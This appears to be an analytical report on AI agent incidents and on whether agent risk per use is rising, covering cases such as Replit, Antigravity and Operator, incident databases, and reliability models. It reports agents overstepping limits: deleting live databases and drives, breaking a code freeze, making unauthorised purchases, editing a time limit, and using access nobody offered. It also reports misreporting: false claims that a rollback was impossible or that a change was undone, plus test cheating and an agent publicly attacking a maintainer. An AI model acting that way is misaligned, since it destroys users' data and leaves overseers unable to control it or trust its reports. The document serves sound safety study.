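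The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He believed this at first, and the loss could have become permanent if he hadn't tried a rollback anyway. It worked, according to his posts, which The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts. Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature and said that it covered database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

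Some details remain uncertain. Lemkin's widely repeated remark that he told the agent something eleven times in capital letters has different contexts in different accounts. In SaaStr's, he was warning the agent not to change code during the freeze. In The Register's, the remark follows a complaint about a database of 4,000 invented people. The agent's explanation that it "panicked" when queries returned no results is also weak evidence, because the agent had made the false claim about rollback too. The Stack adds that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubts that an app a few days old should be called "production".

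Replit responded by changing the controls. Within 72 hours, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent restricted to the development one by default. Replit's current documentation describes the same separation for published apps. SaaStr thinks this would have prevented the deletion, but separate databases wouldn't have enforced the freeze. On 20 July Lemkin posted that freezes were unenforceable, and the agent broke his freeze again seconds later.

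Also in July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move some experimental files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to the folder's name. The agent moved the files one at a time, so each overwrote the one before it, and Gupta could not get them back. An approval prompt might not have helped, because each command would have looked reasonable to someone who thought the folder existed.

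Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported similar losses. In June 2025, one user who was moving a web project to a different framework wrote that the agent failed to delete some old files, then deleted nearly everything on his computer, including Cursor. He had let it run commands without asking for his approval. Recovery software restored little. This is one user's short account, and we can't tell from it which command deleted the files.

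Google released Antigravity, a coding tool built around its new Gemini 3 model, on 18 November 2025. Nine days later, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026), the agent wiped a user's drive. The user, a Greek photographer who gave his name as Tassos M, was building a program to sort photographs by rating. Windows Central reports that he needed to clear the cache of temporary files before restarting the program's server, and asked Antigravity to do this.

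The agent ran the command `rmdir /s /q d:\`. In Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. The path should have led to the project's cache, but it pointed to the top of the D: drive. The files bypassed the Recycle Bin, and attempts to recover them largely failed. Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. In The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), he accepted part of the blame and attributed the rest to a design with no guard against obviously dangerous commands.

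Descriptions of this case differ on two points that affect how to classify it. The machine-written entry in the OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) describes a tool "bypassing safeguards" and an irreversible loss of data. But the user had turned off the approval step before the agent ran anything, and although the deletion couldn't be undone, he had most of the files on another drive.

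### The cases side by side

| Case | Route | What the agent could reach | Missing control | Lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT, 2023 | Mistake | Web search, files, code | A cap on steps or spending | OpenAI fees |
| ChaosGPT, 2023 | Neither (the user asked for harm) | Web search, a Twitter account | Approval of each step, which the user had turned off | None known |
| Redwood desktop, 2024 | Overreach, then a mistake | Every command its owner could run | Approval of commands | Probably only repair time |
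| The AI Scientist, 2024 | Overreach (arguable) | The code it was running | A time limit outside the editable code | None known |
| o1-preview, 2024 | Overreach (arguable) | A test network and, by accident, its host | A closed host interface | None |
| Operator, 2025 | Overreach | Shopping accounts with saved cards | A payment block outside the model | $31.43 |
| Replit, 2025 | Overreach | The live database | A separate development database | None after the rollback |
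| Gemini CLI, 2025 | Mistake | The user's files | A check that the folder existed, or a backup | Lost files |
| Cursor, 2025 | Mistake | Most of the computer | Approval of commands | Lost files |
| Antigravity, 2025 | Mistake | A whole drive | Approval, or a limit to the project folder | Files with no other copy |

Some of these incidents could reasonably be coded differently. OpenAI called Operator's purchase a mistake, and Fowler's remark about adding eggs to the basket may have made it unclear whether Operator should price the order or place it. The purchase counts as overreach here because buying required a confirmation that Fowler never gave. The Replit deletion counts as overreach only if Lemkin's account of the freeze is right, and the agent may well have misread the state of the database too.

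Requiring approval would have helped more in some cases than in others. A reviewer of Antigravity's command would have had to notice that a path ended too early. In the Redwood case, the user had asked only for a connection, so seeing the word "upgrade" would have been enough to spot the problem.

Lemkin's freeze and Operator's confirmation step worked only if the model followed them, so changing the model could change how well they worked even if the controls themselves stayed the same. A new model may follow a freeze far more reliably than the old one, or less reliably. If the agent works in a database separate from the live records, those records can survive even if it ignores the freeze.

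### Would a weaker model have done the same?

Nobody reran these episodes with another model, so any answer is a judgement about how difficult the harmful action was.

Given the same access and the same request, a weaker model would probably have caused the Gemini CLI, Cursor and Antigravity file losses at least as often. GPT-4 could have written Antigravity's one-line command in 2023. Moving files into a folder that doesn't exist takes no skill either, and a weaker model would be less likely to notice that the folder was missing.

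The Replit deletion was also technically easy, but the agent first had to be good enough for Lemkin to keep using it. He put in more than 100 hours and built something that held records he cared about. With Auto-GPT he would probably have given up on the first day, before the database held anything to lose. So a weaker model with the same permissions might have been safer because nobody would have trusted it with the work.

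Other cases required skill. The agent that broke the Redwood desktop had to find a machine on a network, log in, and keep a long upgrade going. A weaker agent would probably have stalled before reaching the boot settings. Operator also needed skill to get through an online checkout. In the same week, it got a date wrong on a calendar and missed a minus sign in the price of an internet plan, so it was barely competent enough to make the purchase.

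The o1-preview episode depends most clearly on capability. A weaker model that found the target missing would most likely have reported a failure or repeated the same command. o1-preview had the knowledge needed to recognise and use an open management interface, which was exposed to any model that ran the test.

The change to Sakana's time limit is an intermediate case. A much weaker model could have changed one number in a file, but it would less often have produced an experiment that ran long enough to hit the limit.

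ChaosGPT is the only case where it is simple to say whether a weaker model would have done less harm. Given the same goals, a weaker model would have been just as harmless, and perhaps more so, since the GPT-3.5 agent refused to take part.

### Would a stronger model have avoided it?

A stronger model would probably have avoided some of the mistakes. Better coding agents more often check that a folder exists before moving files into it, and a stronger Operator should be better at distinguishing a request to find something from a request to buy it. The argument that capability improves safety is most convincing in such cases, because the agent is working toward the result the user wants and only the execution goes wrong.

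But the agent behind the Antigravity deletion ran on what was then Google's newest model, and even stronger models have since made similar errors. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the live database and saved snapshots of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. In another report, Anthropic's Claude Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop.

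The case most similar to Replit's is the data loss at PocketOS in 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, posting as lifeof_jer, describes how an agent in Cursor deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in a single nine-second request. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a later and more capable model from the developer whose models Lemkin had used. Both agents could delete live data, but Lemkin's backups survived.

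So a stronger model can still make the error. To know whether it does so less often, we would need to count uses as well as failures. Nobody has published the number of sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 had the same access and did no harm.

A stronger model could avoid the damage from overreach in two ways. On Shlegeris's desktop, it might have connected, reported the address and stopped, or it might have completed the unrequested upgrade correctly and left a machine that booted. Shlegeris would have had a working computer either way, but the agent would have stayed within its instructions only in the first case. The second case would probably never have become news, and the same behavior could do more damage on the next machine.

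The AI Scientist and o1-preview cases both make it hard to tell whether more capable agents would cause more incidents. A stronger research agent could speed up its experiment to fit the time limit, but it could equally be better at finding where the limit is set. In OpenAI's test, a stronger model would have found the open interface at least as easily as o1-preview did. Whether it used the interface would depend on how its developer had trained it to treat access that nobody had offered, not on how capable it was.

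ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity, shows that whether more capable agents cause more incidents depends heavily on their training. A current commercial model would very likely refuse that goal, because developers train their models to refuse such requests. If someone removed that training without reducing the models' abilities, the more capable model would be more dangerous.

### Skill and access grew together

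The cases suggest that early agents failed before they could do harm, while later ones had both the skill to complete an action and the write access to do harm with it. Auto-GPT lost track of its task between searches. By 2025, agents could work on an app for days, complete a checkout or reorganise a disk, and users had given them access to a live database, saved credit cards and an entire drive.

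This history is plausible, but it doesn't show what would have happened if only the agents' skill had grown. The next table gives invented figures for incidents per 1,000 runs under four different explanations. "Narrow" access means little more than web search and a scratch folder. "Wide" access includes live data and permission to change it.

| What drives harm | Weak agent, narrow access | Weak agent, wide access | Strong agent, narrow access | Strong agent, wide access |
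|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access alone | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Skill alone | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Skill and access together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Access, with skill reducing harm | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The public record consists mostly of weak agents with narrow access in 2023 and strong agents with wide access in 2025. All four explanations predict 0 incidents for the first group and 4 for the second, so the rise fits each of them equally well. Their predictions differ when a deployer keeps wide access and replaces a weak model with a strong one. Incidents stay at 4 if access alone matters, rise from 0 to 4 under either of the next two explanations, and fall from 8 to 4 under the last.

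A few cases come close to the two middle columns. OpenAI believed it had given o1-preview, a strong agent for its time, narrow access, and no harm followed. But the access was wider than OpenAI thought, and the target was a test system with nothing valuable on it. Replit narrowed its agent's access without announcing a new model at the same time, which is close to the right comparison. But that comparison requires deletion rates from before and after the change, and the accounts of the case describe only one deletion.

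Weak agents with wide access are the hardest to find because people give an agent more access once it seems able to use it. In his early posts, Lemkin was delighted by how much the agent could build, and he kept extending the project until the database was worth protecting. Companies behave similarly when they design products. A Turbo mode would have had little appeal in an agent that users had to correct at every step. Greater skill therefore probably caused some of the wider access, and a comparison that holds access fixed leaves out that part of skill's effect.

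Wider access can also make the same error more harmful. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents built with the open-source framework OpenClaw, argues that more autonomy and access can turn small conceptual mistakes into irreversible actions, even when the underlying model is strong at isolated tasks. Antigravity's error fits that description, since the same wrong path would have produced an error message if the agent had been confined to the project folder.

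In December 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, took down a cost-reporting service in parts of mainland China for 13 hours. Oso, a company that sells access-control software, records in its register *AI Agents Gone Rogue* that an AWS engineer let the coding agent Kiro fix a problem in a live system without the required peer approval and with broader permissions than expected. AWS attributed the outage to a failure of user access control, not to the AI's autonomy, and responded with mandatory peer review and tighter permissions. That explanation is reasonable, since narrower permissions might well have prevented the outage. But a better decision by the agent might also have prevented it, and we can't tell from one outage how often a more capable agent would have made that decision with the same permissions.

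## Do rising incident counts show a rising risk per use?

Several groups now collect hundreds of AI incidents, and their counts are rising. The counts alone don't show the risk per use, because they also depend on how many runs agents make and how many incidents people notice and report. None of the main collections includes the number of runs.

### Databases built on news

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection that opened in November 2020. By October 2025 it held more than 1,200 incidents, including 279 added that year, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The database covers harms and near misses from any algorithmic system, so it counts a coding agent's deletion alongside fake pornographic images and rigged shopping searches. One entry may cover a single event or several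 that the press reported as one story.

Hoffmann attributes the recent surge in incidents to wider use of AI. She also warns that the mix of incidents in the database may not match what happens in the world, because the database depends on journalists, who favour striking events and topics already under debate. Editors can also add incidents late. The database's review of early 2026, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), covers the incidents added in those months, regardless of when they happened.

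The OECD's incident monitor has a similar weakness. According to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), both collections draw heavily or exclusively on news reports. The same newspaper story can produce an entry in each, as with the Antigravity deletion, so a rise in one doesn't independently confirm a rise in the other.

Hoffmann's one conclusion about capability is that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with it, since many incidents involve single-purpose systems such as search rankings. That is a good reason not to regulate only the largest models. But we can't infer much from it about the effect of replacing the model inside an agent, because a search ranking and a coding agent differ in purpose and access as well as in capability.

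### Screenshots posted on X

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, wanted a source that didn't depend on journalists. Users often post screenshots when an AI system does something alarming, so the researchers collected such posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and filtered them in four steps.

| Step | What remained | Number |
|---|---|---|
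| Keyword search | Posts that mention AI, contain a word linked to scheming or alarm, and include an image or a shared chat | 3,391,950 |
| Quick screen by a cheap language model, told to keep borderline posts | Possible reports | 183,420 |
| Scoring from 0 to 9 by Claude Opus 4.6 | Posts with a score of 5 or more | 895 |
| Merging posts about the same event | "Scheming-related incidents" | 698 |

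A score of 5 requires a screenshot or transcript that is more plausibly explained by something scheming-related than by an ordinary error. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5 and only one scored 8. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 would therefore have left 182 incidents.

The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This level of agreement is respectable for this kind of judgement, but it doesn't show that a screenshot is genuine or that the user described the context correctly.

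The merging left some duplicates. Five posts about Replit each count as a separate incident. Two of them appear to describe the deletion of Lemkin's database in July 2025, three months before the study period began. Two others are about the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' failures. A few duplicates barely affect a total of 698, but they show how an old event can be counted in the month when someone retells it.

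The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this rise with two other series from X to check whether people were simply posting more about AI.

| Series | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the quick screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

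A trend fitted to the daily counts shows growth of about 47% a month. Adjusting for the volume of both kinds of post reduces this to roughly 27%, still far more than chance would explain. Growing discussion therefore accounts for some of the rise but probably not all of it.

The comparison doesn't account for growing use. During those five months, developers released a string of new models and agent products, including the OpenClaw framework in November and Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Someone who switches from asking a chatbot questions to leaving an agent at work all day creates many more chances for something to go wrong. A log of an agent deleting files is also stronger evidence than a screenshot of an odd answer, so it is more likely to score a 5. Heavier use and stronger evidence would both raise the count even if no agent had become more dangerous.

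Publicity could also raise the incident count. One OpenClaw agent bulk-deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring her commands to stop, and that event produced 112 of the 895 high-scoring posts. The researchers counted those 112 posts as one incident, but people who read about it may have become more willing to post about their own, smaller losses, and each of those counts as a new incident.

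Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of this. They list more capable models, wider adoption, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies as possible causes, and say their method can't separate them because it lacks "denominator data". The denominator is the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed, whether or not it did.

### What the word "scheming" covers

The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but it counts "scheming-related" incidents, which need to meet only one part of that definition. An agent that openly ignores an instruction can therefore be counted.

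The journalist Satyen Bordoloi argues in a Sify opinion piece that the word implies a human schemer with a plan and a hidden agenda. He thinks the agents that deleted files probably misunderstood an instruction, lost track of the context or had ambiguous permissions. The researchers concede much of this. They write that the line between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals is "inherently blurred", and that the most harmful cases in their data may well come from limited ability.

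Bordoloi is less convincing on the study's highest-scoring case. An agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When the volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Bordoloi suggests the agent's owner might have ordered the attack. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the owner later released the agent's standing instructions, which weren't explicitly designed to produce such behaviour. That makes an order less likely, although the owner could have given one separately.

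The label also affects what the trend can show about capability. The researchers told Claude to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, which keeps most mistakes out of the count. If better models make fewer mistakes but overstep their limits more often, the data set would show the increase in overstepping but miss most of the drop in mistakes. The exclusion is also incomplete, since the 698 include the Antigravity deletion, which looks like a mistake with a file path.

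### Bug reports about coding assistants

GitHub, where programmers share code, also hosts users' public reports of software problems, called issues. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) draws on 16,586 issues from the pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues concerned safety, leaving 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of those. The study covers harm during ordinary work and excludes deliberate attacks.

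Instruction violations appear in 40.4% of the 547 incidents, destructive operations in 24.5% and authorisation bypasses in 18.3%. These shares overlap because an incident can belong to several categories. In one case, a developer told Claude Code to add code without modifying existing code. It changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely reported that it had undone the change. The researchers rated 326 of the incidents as high or critical in severity, but people are more likely to report a deleted project than a minor editing mistake.

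These percentages are shares of the reported failures. If a new model halved the rate of every kind of failure, the agent would be twice as safe, but destructive operations would still make up 24.5% of incidents. The finding that bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of incidents has the same problem. Al Hasan and Biswas say in their results that giving an agent the power to change a codebase makes a breakdown significantly more likely, but they later caution that they can't estimate the chance of failure for any task because they have no record of successful runs. They are right to be cautious, because although write access may well raise the risk, people probably also use coding agents more for fixing bugs than for writing documentation.

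The monthly figures rise until August 2025 and then fluctuate: 47 in June, 100 in July, 182 in August, 99 in October and 179 in December. They count category labels, and one incident can have several. Models improved throughout this period, but a steady effect of capability in either direction would be hard to see in such an uneven series.

Reports of an agent losing track of earlier instructions or of the state of a project show a clearer pattern. They fell from 22 in September to 16 in October, 8 in November and 7 in December. Between October and December, their share of all labels fell from about 16% to 4%. If use and reporting grew equally for every kind of failure, that growth doesn't affect the shares, and forgetting did become rarer relative to the other failures. Al Hasan and Biswas think models with longer memories are a plausible cause, but they can't confirm it because the reports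 don't consistently record the model version. The change in share doesn't show whether the other failures became more or less common per run.

### Counting what developers disclose

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller, more selective catalogue of 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach and for deception, and finds elements of both in 25.

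| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Of those 21, 13 concern Claude Mythos Preview, 7 concern Claude Opus 4.7 and 1 concerns Claude Opus 4.6. METR included every public incident that a developer had described in enough detail, so a longer and more candid system card adds more cases. The counts therefore don't show that Mythos Preview misbehaves 13 times as often as Opus 4.6.

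According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR began the catalogue for an assessment in which Google and Meta took part. Yet none of the public cases comes from either company's documents. Their agents may have behaved better, or the companies may have published less. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

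METR's own tests don't provide a rate either. Its staff found more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating, then quickly reviewed them and chose the most interesting for the catalogue. This is a sensible way to show what agents can do, and METR doesn't present the total as a measure of frequency. Treating it as one gives developers a reason to disclose less.

### Five times the incidents, ten times the runs

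The number of incidents in any of these collections is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = runs × incidents per run × share of incidents that reach the collection

Suppose every incident is recorded, and agents cause 100 incidents in 1 million runs one month and 500 incidents in 10 million runs some months later. The monthly count has risen fivefold, but the rate has fallen from 1 in 10,000 runs to 1 in 20,000, so each run is half as risky. The public still suffers 400 more incidents a month.

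Applying the same formula to the 4.9-fold rise on X gives the figures below. Each is the change in risk per run that would produce that rise under invented assumptions about use and reporting.

| | Runs double | Runs grow 5 times | Runs grow 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share recorded | 2.45 times the risk | 0.98 times | 0.49 times |
| Share recorded doubles | 1.23 times | 0.49 times | 0.25 times |

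The same incident count is consistent with a risk per run that more than doubled, fell to a quarter, or changed by any amount in between. Assuming steady reporting, risk per run rose only if agent runs grew less than 4.9-fold in those months.

Even the correct rate per run could be misleading, because the mix of permissions may change along with the model. In another invented case, the new model causes half as many incidents as the old one at each level of access.

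| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per 100,000 runs with narrow access | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incidents per 100,000 runs with wide access | 20 | 10 |
| Share of runs with wide access | 10% | 50% |
| Incidents per 100,000 runs overall | 2.9 | 5.25 |

The overall rate nearly doubles because users trust the new model with more. A company that kept its permissions unchanged would have had half as many incidents.

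### What could stand in for the number of runs

The figures in these studies that could pass for denominators mostly count online posts, not uses of AI. Bordoloi divides the 698 incidents by about 180,000 screened posts, gets 0.39%, and infers that AI systems show no scheming 99.61% of the time. But a language model had already picked out those posts as suspicious. Dividing by all 3.4 million collected posts would give 0.02%, and a stricter screen would have given a higher figure than 0.39%, even if agents had behaved exactly the same. His proposal to sample ordinary users' chats at random is sounder, although the 100 users he suggests would be far too few for an event as rare as a wiped drive.

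The 1.3-fold growth in negative posts about AI is no better a measure of use, because a programmer can go from one agent run a day to fifty without posting more often. On GitHub, incidents can be compared with the total number of issues, and the 547 confirmed incidents make up 3.3% of that total. But this share would rise if a developer fixed ordinary bugs and left the dangerous ones alone, even though the risk per use had not changed.

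Sales and subscriber numbers are closer measures because they at least rise with use. But they usually combine chat with agent work, and one subscription can cover anything from an occasional question to a team of agents running overnight. Counts of text processed can be skewed by long runs, since one can use as much text as hundreds of short ones. Any of these measures might show whether use grew twofold or tenfold, which would rule out part of the table above, but none of them shows how many runs had permission to delete a database.

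Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report bad reactions to medicines. Such reports are good at revealing that a reaction exists, but to learn how common it is, researchers also need to know how many people took the medicine and at what dose. For agents, the equivalent usage data is mostly in developers' logs.

### Data that would settle the matter

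A developer could answer the question for its own product by recording the model version, permissions and outcome of every run, including the great majority without incidents. It would then compare the old and new models on runs with the same permissions, approval rule and monitoring. The comparison should cover weeks when both models were available, so that a news story or a change in the product affects both equally. Assigning models to runs at random would be better, because users tend to save their hardest tasks for the newest model.

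The developer would also have to find incidents in the same way for both models, for example by checking a random sample of runs and every run that ended in a deletion or a restored backup. Volunteered complaints aren't enough, since people may be more likely to publicise a new model's failures than an old one's.

If the old model causes an incident in 1 run in 10,000 and the new one in 1 in 20,000, such a study would need about 470,000 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The old model would cause about 47 incidents in those runs and the new one about 24. Outside researchers would struggle to pay for that many runs, but a popular coding agent should reach that number in ordinary use.

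An easier first step would be for coding tools to attach the model version and permission settings automatically to every bug report. With that data, Al Hasan and Biswas could have checked whether newer models really forget less. If developers also published the number of runs each month for each version and setting, outsiders could roughly estimate the rate of reported incidents per run without seeing anyone's private work.

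## Do mistakes become rarer as agents take on longer tasks?

Developers could use their logs to count how often agents make harmful mistakes, but none has published such a count. In its absence, a short formula shows how mistakes add up over a long task, leaving deliberate overreach aside. Suppose an agent has the same chance, h, of making a harmful mistake at every step, whatever happened at the steps before. It gets through one step safely with probability 1 − h and through n steps with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, so:

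chance of at least one mistake = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

Here are invented figures for an old agent and a new one that makes half as many mistakes per step.

| | Mistakes per step | Steps | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, short task | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% |
| New agent, short task | 0.05% | 100 | 4.9% |
| Old agent, long task | 0.1% | 400 | 33% |
| New agent, long task | 0.05% | 400 | 18% |

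The new agent is safer at every step and on any given task. But if its owner gave the old agent 100-step tasks and gives the new one 400-step tasks, the risk per task almost doubles, from 9.5% to 18%. To keep it at 9.5%, the new agent would need an error rate of 0.025% per step. In general, the risk per task falls only if the error rate per step shrinks faster than tasks grow.

### An agent's half-life

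Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the same idea to real agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covers 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR measures the length of a task by how long a person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon, T50, is the task length at which its success rate is 50%.

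In Ord's model, the "step" is a minute of human working time, not an action by the agent. If the chance of failing is the same in every such minute, then:

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T50)

T50 is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its predicted success rate is 80% on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of 10 hours would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than nine minutes.

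Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, which has an extra parameter. He thought this suggested that a long task is a chain of subtasks in which any failure ruins the whole, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the curve predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% of tasks that long. People may be better at correcting their errors, or the data may mix people of different ability.

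METR's data measures task failure, which differs from harm. An agent that gives up on a bug usually harms nobody, while another can fix the bug but delete a folder in the process. The half-life therefore describes how failures accumulate with task length, and a deployer can't use it to estimate how many incidents to expect. It is still a useful benchmark for longer tasks. An agent with a two-hour half-life fails 29% of one-hour tasks, and one with a ten-hour half-life fails 29% of five-hour tasks. If users lengthen tasks in proportion to the half-life, the failure rate per task stays the same.

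### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR also calculated 80% time horizons, and found them four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Ord's model predicts they would be about three times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Both horizons doubled about every 200 days, so newer models could handle longer tasks at either level of reliability, but the ratio between the horizons hardly changed. METR concluded that models which sometimes succeed on difficult tasks can't reliably do tasks of moderate length. METR had too few tasks to measure 95% horizons confidently.

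More recent horizons are much longer and harder to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the old ratio still applied, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of roughly three to four hours at 80%.

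Even an 80% success rate is a low standard for an agent that can change live data, since it allows one failure in every five tasks. At 99%, the answer depends heavily on whether the failure rate is constant.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

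chance of success = exp(−(t / λ)ᵏ)

λ sets how long the agent typically lasts, and k sets how its failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6, with little change from older models to newer ones. For people, k was about 0.37. Newer models had a larger λ, which means a lower failure rate throughout the task.

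If k is 0.6, an agent that completes half of its ten-hour tasks will complete 35% of twenty-hour tasks, compared with 25% if its failure rate were constant. But it will do worse on short tasks than it would at a constant rate, and its 99% horizon will be about half a minute instead of nearly nine minutes. METR's type of curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does, and the data don't show which curve is right. Ord called such horizons "deeply uncertain".

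The evidence for a falling rate has since weakened. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same pattern can appear when the failure rate is constant within every task but some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks (the average of 81% and 1%). If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would complete only 25% of two-hour tasks, so the rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task.

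Running each task several times can help separate these explanations. If the agent solves some tasks on every run and fails others on every run, the tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Zhao used the rate at which two runs of the same task both succeed to estimate k, and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model.

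For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates even suggest a rising rate. The newer data are less clear. When Zhao excluded tasks whose lengths were estimated rather than measured by timing people, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. An apparent rise could also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Zhao's method relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as that a task's difficulty per minute doesn't depend on its length. A constant rate is a sensible starting point for rough calculations, but a poor basis for promising 99% reliability.

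### Mistakes that agents repair

The simple formula also assumes that agents never repair their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do harm, its effective error rate is h × (1 − r). Suppose the new agent in the first table repairs half of its mistakes and the old one repairs none. The new agent's risk on a 400-step task then drops from 18% to 9.5%, which is the same as the old agent's risk on a short task. If the new agent repairs 80% of its mistakes, its risk drops to 3.9%.

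Agents seem to be getting better at recovering from mistakes. METR's staff read a sample of failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model, and found the newer one much more able to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information without being told to.

In their reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues found a similar contrast. When they made tools fail at random 20% of the time, with faults such as timeouts and login errors, most models coped well. But many models lost accuracy when GPT-4o reworded each request in five ways that kept its meaning, though the latest models generally did modestly better.

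Agents may therefore recover well from faults that produce an error message but badly from misunderstandings that don't. Some damage also can't be repaired. Better recovery would not have saved the files on Tassos's drive, because Antigravity deleted them with one command. So better recovery probably prevents more small mistakes than large ones.

An agent could also avoid harm by recognising that it might have failed and asking a person to check. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence after finishing a task. They measured, among other things, whether agents were more confident when they had succeeded than when they had failed. Calibration alone doesn't show this. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a reviewer decide which tasks to check. On the customer-service tasks, newer models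 were generally better at telling their successes from their failures. On the GAIA assistant tasks, they showed no clear improvement, and some of the newest were worse.

### Are the remaining failures more erratic?

Rabanser and colleagues gave each agent every task five times, with the model's randomness set to zero where that setting was adjustable. Even so, agents often failed on some runs of tasks they had solved on others. They tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The researchers think such an agent could be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable for work that nobody checks.

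As tasks got harder across GAIA's three levels of difficulty, consistency rose steadily for some models and fell steadily for others, while the amount of computing that agents used became less predictable for most. The study covers two sets of tasks and one agent set-up for each, so other products may behave differently. Its published version corrects the consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so figures quoted from that preprint may be wrong.

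Hägele and colleagues looked at length more directly and found that errors become more erratic as models reason for longer or take more actions. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, on tasks that included science questions and repairs to real software.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could have explained this pattern. To check, the researchers split runs of the same question into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer runs were substantially more erratic, although their success rate was about the same. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern, but length may not be the cause either, because a run can become long when the agent has already gone wrong and is trying to recover.

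These results describe how failures vary and don't show that longer runs fail more often. They matter to a deployer mainly because erratic failures are hard to catch in advance. An agent that fails at random on 5% of runs has a 60% chance of passing ten test runs in a row. Consistent failures are easier to find, and METR's unanimous runs suggest that many failures are consistent.

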